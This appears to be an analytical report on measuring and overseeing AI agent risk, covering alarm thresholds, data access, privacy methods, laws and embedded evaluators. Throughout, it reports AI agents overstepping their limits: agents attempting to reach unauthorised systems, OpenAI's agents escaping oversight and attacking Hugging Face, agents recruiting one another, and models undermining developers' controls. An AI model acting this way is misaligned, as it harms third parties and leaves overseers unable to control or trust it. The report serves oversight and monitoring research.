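The figures on computing power are the easiest to distort. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic put roughly 6 per cent of its AI research computing into safety in a sample week in July. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. A competitor that counted such work as safety would report a higher share without doing any more safety work. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, Anthropic also concedes that the line between work AI leads and work AI only collaborates on is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require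 a common method and outside validation.

Outside reviewers can check some of this. In November METR estimated, from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade automatically. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

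### Turning a measure into a trigger

A measure changes behaviour only if someone has decided in advance what to do when it reaches a certain level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers set a precise threshold for every indicator of risk, including external ones such as criminals' use of language models. Such thresholds are often missing in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's framework listed unexpected usage after release as a key risk but set no level of such usage that would require the developer to act.

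An AI developer could count confirmed attempts by its internal agents to reach systems they are not authorised to use. This near-miss version of the incident rate can give a warning before anyone is harmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer confirms an average of one attempt in an ordinary week. In about one week a year, something new goes wrong, perhaps a faulty test that rewards breaking out, and the average rises to five.

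When the count reaches the threshold, the developer cuts its agents off from the internet for two days and investigates. A false alarm costs €4 million in lost research. If the developer misses the bad week, its agents break into another company and cause €200 million in damage.

If attempts occur independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events happen in a fixed period. With an average of λ attempts a week, the chance of at least *k* is

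1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

With a threshold of three, the chance of an alarm is about 8 per cent in an ordinary week and 88 per cent in the bad one. Over 51 ordinary weeks the developer can expect 4.1 false alarms, which cost €16 million. The 12 per cent chance of a miss adds €25 million in expected cost.

| Threshold (attempts in a week) | False alarms a year | Chance of missing the bad week | Expected yearly cost |
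|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 4% | €62 million |
| 3 | 4.1 | 12% | €41 million |
| 4 | 1.0 | 27% | €57 million |
| 5 | 0.2 | 44% | €89 million |

A threshold of three has the lowest expected loss, but more than four out of five of its alarms would be false. Managers who don't accept this before the first alarm will be tempted, after the second or third false one, to raise the threshold to five, which doubles the expected loss. If the loss from a miss were ten times as large, a threshold of two would have a lower expected loss than three, despite its 13 or 14 false alarms a year.

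Real false alarms may be less disruptive than the one in this example. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to other models, so they probably lost little research time. But this shift also makes such a restriction less protective, because the other models might misbehave too.

The trigger also depends on people's judgement. California alleges that OpenAI dismissed an alert in June because it assumed the agents' behaviour was part of an evaluation. Staff who assume this will not confirm the attempt, so the count never reaches the threshold. If an alarm stops everyone's work for two days, staff also have a reason to classify borderline cases as harmless. Someone who doesn't lose research time should therefore confirm attempts and check a sample of the cases staff dismissed.

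The developer would also have to count episodes rather than individual agents, because agents that recruit one another, as in the attack on Hugging Face, don't make independent attempts. Finally, someone has to test the shutdown, because at OpenAI in September, staff expected an automatic stop that didn't happen.

### The case against fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes too low as use grows. If the developer in the example doubles its agent activity and nothing else changes, it will confirm two attempts in an ordinary week. A threshold of three would then produce about 16 false alarms a year instead of four. The number of Codex users doubled about every 2.2 months in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a threshold set in January would be far too low by spring.

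The developer could instead set the threshold per million agent-hours, which adjusts for growth. But if activity grows tenfold, this rule allows ten times as many attempted break-ins, and the targeted companies care about the total. Tracking both the rate and the count makes sense, because the rate shows whether agents are behaving worse and the count shows how much harm they could do.

Thresholds also work badly when the risk does not rise in proportion to the measure. In a simple model of automated research, agents do a share *a* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, so the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Raising the automated share from 10 to 20 per cent speeds up research by about 12 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the pace. The model overstates the speedup because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need,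 but people can be a real constraint. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

A threshold can also be set at the wrong event. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before it was fully automated. A trigger set at full automation would come after that acceleration. Many of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose have a related problem, because they measure automation that has already happened. By the time they look worrying, there may be much less time to respond.

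These are good reasons to revise thresholds often, but not to do without them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends developers' early "if-then" commitments, which state what a company will do if its models reach a certain capability. He compares them to the first version of a product, which is released and then improved. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions listed in them.

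Revising the threshold is reasonable as long as the developer isn't simply avoiding the consequences of reaching it, for example by raising it the week after. An expiry date would help prevent this. The developer would recalculate the threshold every three months and after each major model release, publish the reason for any change, and keep the old number in force until an investigation is finished.

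### The measure that would separate the three views

The number of irreversible actions agents take unattended, broken down by who runs the agents, would be the most useful measure for deciding which view of timing is right. If the timing of risks depends on ordinary firms, this number should stay small until many firms connect agents to their payments and records, and then grow roughly with adoption. If the timing depends on the heaviest users, a few accounts should produce most of these actions, and the total could triple in a year when hardly any new firms start using agents.

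For AI developers' own agents, the count would have to include actions that ordinary accounting would miss, such as changing the software that monitors other agents or altering a training run. Even a complete count would not be enough, because developers' agents might take 1 per cent of all such actions and still cause most of the serious incidents. The public record for 2026 suggests that this is true of incidents involving loss of oversight. Comparing each group's incidents per unattended agent-hour would show whether developers' agents are unusually dangerous or whether developers are just better at finding incidents. This would take longer than comparing action counts, because incident rates lag.

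None of the other candidate measures covers all three groups equally well. Agent-hours per human hour describes developers, counts of publicly reachable agents mostly cover agents run by enthusiasts, and counts of payment-capable tools show what people could do but not who does it.

OpenAI is probably closest to being able to produce the breakdown. It has already compared how long Codex runs for individuals, organisations and its own staff, and would need to add approval settings and a classification of actions. Anthropic can classify the actions of its API customers' agents but can't follow a single agent from instruction to payment. Any total would also leave out agents running on open-weight models on private machines, and some attackers already use such agents.

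## What governments and researchers can see of agent use

Nobody can currently count all the irreversible actions agents take unattended, because no company or government sees everything agents do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists three kinds of information about AI after its release: how customers integrate and use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what impacts and incidents follow. Different parties hold each kind, and outsiders mostly see what those parties publish.

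### Who holds which records

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is a feature of her accounting program, and the program's maker pays to use a Claude model over the public API. Anthropic can analyse these tool calls only one at a time, so it could see a request to pay a supplier €3,000 but not that the agent had already paid the same invoice on Monday. The program's maker could find both payments in its session records. The building firm would see €6,000 leave its account, and its bank would see two ordinary transfers made with the firm's login.

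| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Single tool calls from thousands of customers | The rest of the session and its consequences |
| Maker of the agent product | Whole sessions, approval settings, interruptions | What happens after the session ends |
| Firm or person using the agent | Consequences, such as a wrong payment | Why the model did it, and whether others have the same problem |
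| Governments and researchers | Public tools, exposed control pages, reported incidents | Private tools and nearly all ordinary use |

Firms may not see much of what their own agents do either. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* either had no usage monitoring or only notified users once they reached a usage limit. For many business products, the public documentation does not make clear whether customers can follow individual runs.

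Third parties often cannot tell that an agent is involved. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so websites could confirm their source.

The victim of an incident may still notice it before the developer does. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

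### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of the 30 agents as of the end of 2025, using only public information and correspondence with the developers. In the current version of their study, they found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 facts. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives an earlier count of 198.

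About five fields in six had an answer, but 135 of the 240 fields about safety had no public information. Business agents had no public information in 66 per cent of their safety fields, browser agents in 60 per cent and chat agents in 44 per cent. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in one.

The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. Many other developers rely on tests of the underlying model, which leave out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

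An empty field does not prove that a company did no testing. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some fields may be empty because developers weren't interested in answering.

A bigger limitation for judging when agentic risks will arrive is that the Index describes how developers design and document their products, and leaves out agents that companies use only internally. Even with complete answers, it would not show how many payments the agents make or how often a person approves them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the developers of the underlying models, does include indicators on the amount and nature of use. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), what developers disclose after release was one of the weakest areas in that index.

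### Studying use without reading conversations

Developers hold far better data than they publish, but much of it is private messages and company files, so they have software sort the records and show analysts only the totals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Anthropic's system, Clio, in which one model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. A second model turns these features into numbers so that software can group similar conversations, and a third writes a summary of each group. The system discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A fourth model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

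These steps make leaks less likely but do not guarantee anything, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack for extracting private information from such summaries. Google's researchers use a stronger standard called differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system on it for analysing chatbot conversations, and found it more robust in a privacy test than a pipeline modelled on Clio. In its basic form, a procedure *M* is differentially private if

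P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

for every set of possible results *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the published result. With ε = 1, including her data makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the most one person could change the total. The hypothetical heavy users from earlier each have 2,000 unattended actions a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month. If the company caps each person's monthly contribution at 60,000 and sets ε to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 85,000 actions (√2 × 60,000).

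| Group | Unattended actions a month | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 heavy users | 600 million | 0.01% |
| 20 heavy users | 1.2 million | 7% |
| 3 heavy users | 180,000 | 47% |

Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the count of unattended irreversible actions by type of user. Publishing it every month would require more noise, because the privacy loss adds up with each release, but even twelve times as much noise would distort the first total by less than 0.2 per cent. However, the method would hide the activity of a criminal group of three people. Finding such a group requires the provider's own investigators, who can look at individual accounts.

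*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) proposes that users' devices upload their data with a guarantee that the company running the service can inspect only anonymised totals. This would answer the privacy objection more completely than any other available option, but it could also make incidents harder to investigate. After its agents' break-ins, Anthropic searched millions of stored transcripts, which it could not have done if it had kept only totals.

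### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders who see only a company's aggregate data can't tell whether its classifier labeled actions correctly, which records the company left out, or which results it decided not to publish. For example, they know that Anthropic's classifier sometimes overstated human involvement only because Anthropic checked and said so.

Sampling can also hide how much of all activity comes from the heaviest users. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Users spend about 20 hours a week with the tool on average, so the sample must cover only a small part of what most of them did. It is suitable for studying typical sessions, but measuring the heaviest users' share of activity would require their complete records.

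Anthropic has tried letting outside researchers, including METR, study its usage data. The researchers saw aggregated results that had passed the same legal and privacy review as Anthropic's internal work, but no raw conversations. Anthropic calls this kind of sharing largely unprecedented in AI. The researchers could ask their own questions, which is better than only reading a company's reports, but they could not check the answers against the underlying records.

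Researchers can also get data directly from users. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people sold through a data company, which removed direct identifiers before passing them on. The developers had no say in what the researchers looked at. But fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer their histories, and employees usually have no right to sell their firm's records, so this method works better for studying personal chats than agents in a payments office.

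METR had unusually close access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of product releases, so repeats could show how internal deployment changes between releases. The exercise does not cover customers' agents.

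### Watching from outside

Governments can collect public traces without anyone's consent. *How are AI agents used?*, a study of 177,000 agent tools, is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and the institute has put the tools' monthly installation counts on a public dashboard. A central bank can use this data to see early on that developers are building payment tools, but it can't tell whether any bank's customers use them.

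*Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes further and proposes searching public sources and internet infrastructure for signs that agents have escaped control. British internet providers already have to keep a year of records, and the paper suggests investigating whether that system could also cover traffic patterns typical of AI. This would help reconstruct an incident months later, but it would also extend surveillance of everyone's connections. The paper notes that the organisations best placed to do this monitoring rely on short-term grants and often depend on the companies they watch.

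### What laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the broadest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. They don't have to report smaller problems, such as a few duplicate payments, or how much people use their agents. The European Commission can request any information it needs to check compliance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the EU's code of practice for these models also requires monitoring after release. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers can generally meet the Act's updating duties with periodic reports, which may not let regulators follow agents effectively. It calls for continuous visibility into how agents behave.

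Separate EU rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will require firms to keep logs and developers to monitor their products in use. These rules do not apply yet, and they would probably not cover an agent that pays a building firm's invoices.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover developers' own agents. However, the law was written for disasters, and its critical incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack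 on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is doubtful that it would qualify. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting limit and takes effect only in January 2027.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law instead, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The case also shows that a government may learn little even when it can demand documents. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

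Federal arrangements are voluntary. Five developers let the Commerce Department test their models before release, but The Next Web reports that the agreements have no basis in statute. The tests would not show what customers do with a model afterwards. In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

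| Rule or pledge | Binding? | What it covers beyond model tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes | Serious incidents; other information on request |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not yet applicable | Logs and monitoring in use |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Critical incidents; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Critical incidents |
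| US pre-release testing agreements | No | Nothing |
| White House accord | No | Companies' own monitoring; outside review of safety practices |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | How it builds and deploys models, terms unsettled |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Only by contract | Training and internal use |

None of these requires a company to report regularly how many actions its customers' agents take, what permissions the agents have, or how much supervision they get. Regulators will therefore receive incident counts without the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates.

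### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could examine how it deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first such evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

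OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have quite different jobs.

- Apollo Research has the widest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, including during internal deployment.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader review of monitoring is still under negotiation.
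- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Only Apollo's work clearly covers agents in everyday internal use, and none of the four will study how customers use agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This matters because the summer's incidents raised the question of why staff missed or misread the warnings.

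Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the assessors "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They have reason to be critical of their former employer, but the published terms support their view.

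Apollo negotiated a useful protection against OpenAI removing findings just because they are unfavourable, though OpenAI may still redact confidential information. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before it publishes anything learned from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Trade secrets, security and possible ways round them

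Developers worry that evaluators will carry valuable information to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure seems reasonable, but the first would discourage employees from speaking freely.

Trade secrets are a strong objection to publishing training methods, although those methods are sometimes needed to judge a model's risk. They are a weaker objection to publishing usage figures. OpenAI has already published how many hours its agents run at the 99th percentile and how fast token use is growing at its largest customers. A company that considers its totals commercially sensitive could publish them as indexes, with January set at 100. The indexes would show whether unattended payments are growing faster than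 total agent use without revealing either total.

Evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they drafted and redacted their report on Hugging Face with the risk in mind of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A law could guarantee all three, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. An audit limited to security would not cover how customers use their agents.

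Sharing data between companies creates a security risk, because attackers who obtained a list of suspicious patterns would know what to avoid. *Signals in the Noise* suggests copying the way financial firms share signs of fraud. Developers would share indicators of unusual agent activity with each other and with independent monitors, without handing over customers' data or their own technology. Both sides would have reason to take part, because developers see patterns they have no mandate to investigate, and monitors have the mandate but lack the data. Voluntary sharing would probably work best against criminals, whom every company wants to stop, and worst for incidents that would embarrass the developer reporting them.

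Measuring accidents requires linking agents' actions to their results. Agents could carry a verifiable identifier when they act, as ChatGPT Agent already does on websites. Without reading a customer's instructions or knowing which model the agent runs on, a bank could then calculate the share of agent payments that its customers dispute. This would give the first real incident rate for ordinary use. The organizations involved would also need to describe events in the same way. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from a workshop of about 140 experts held by NIST, the US standards agency, offers a start by sorting agents' tools according to what they do and what they can change.
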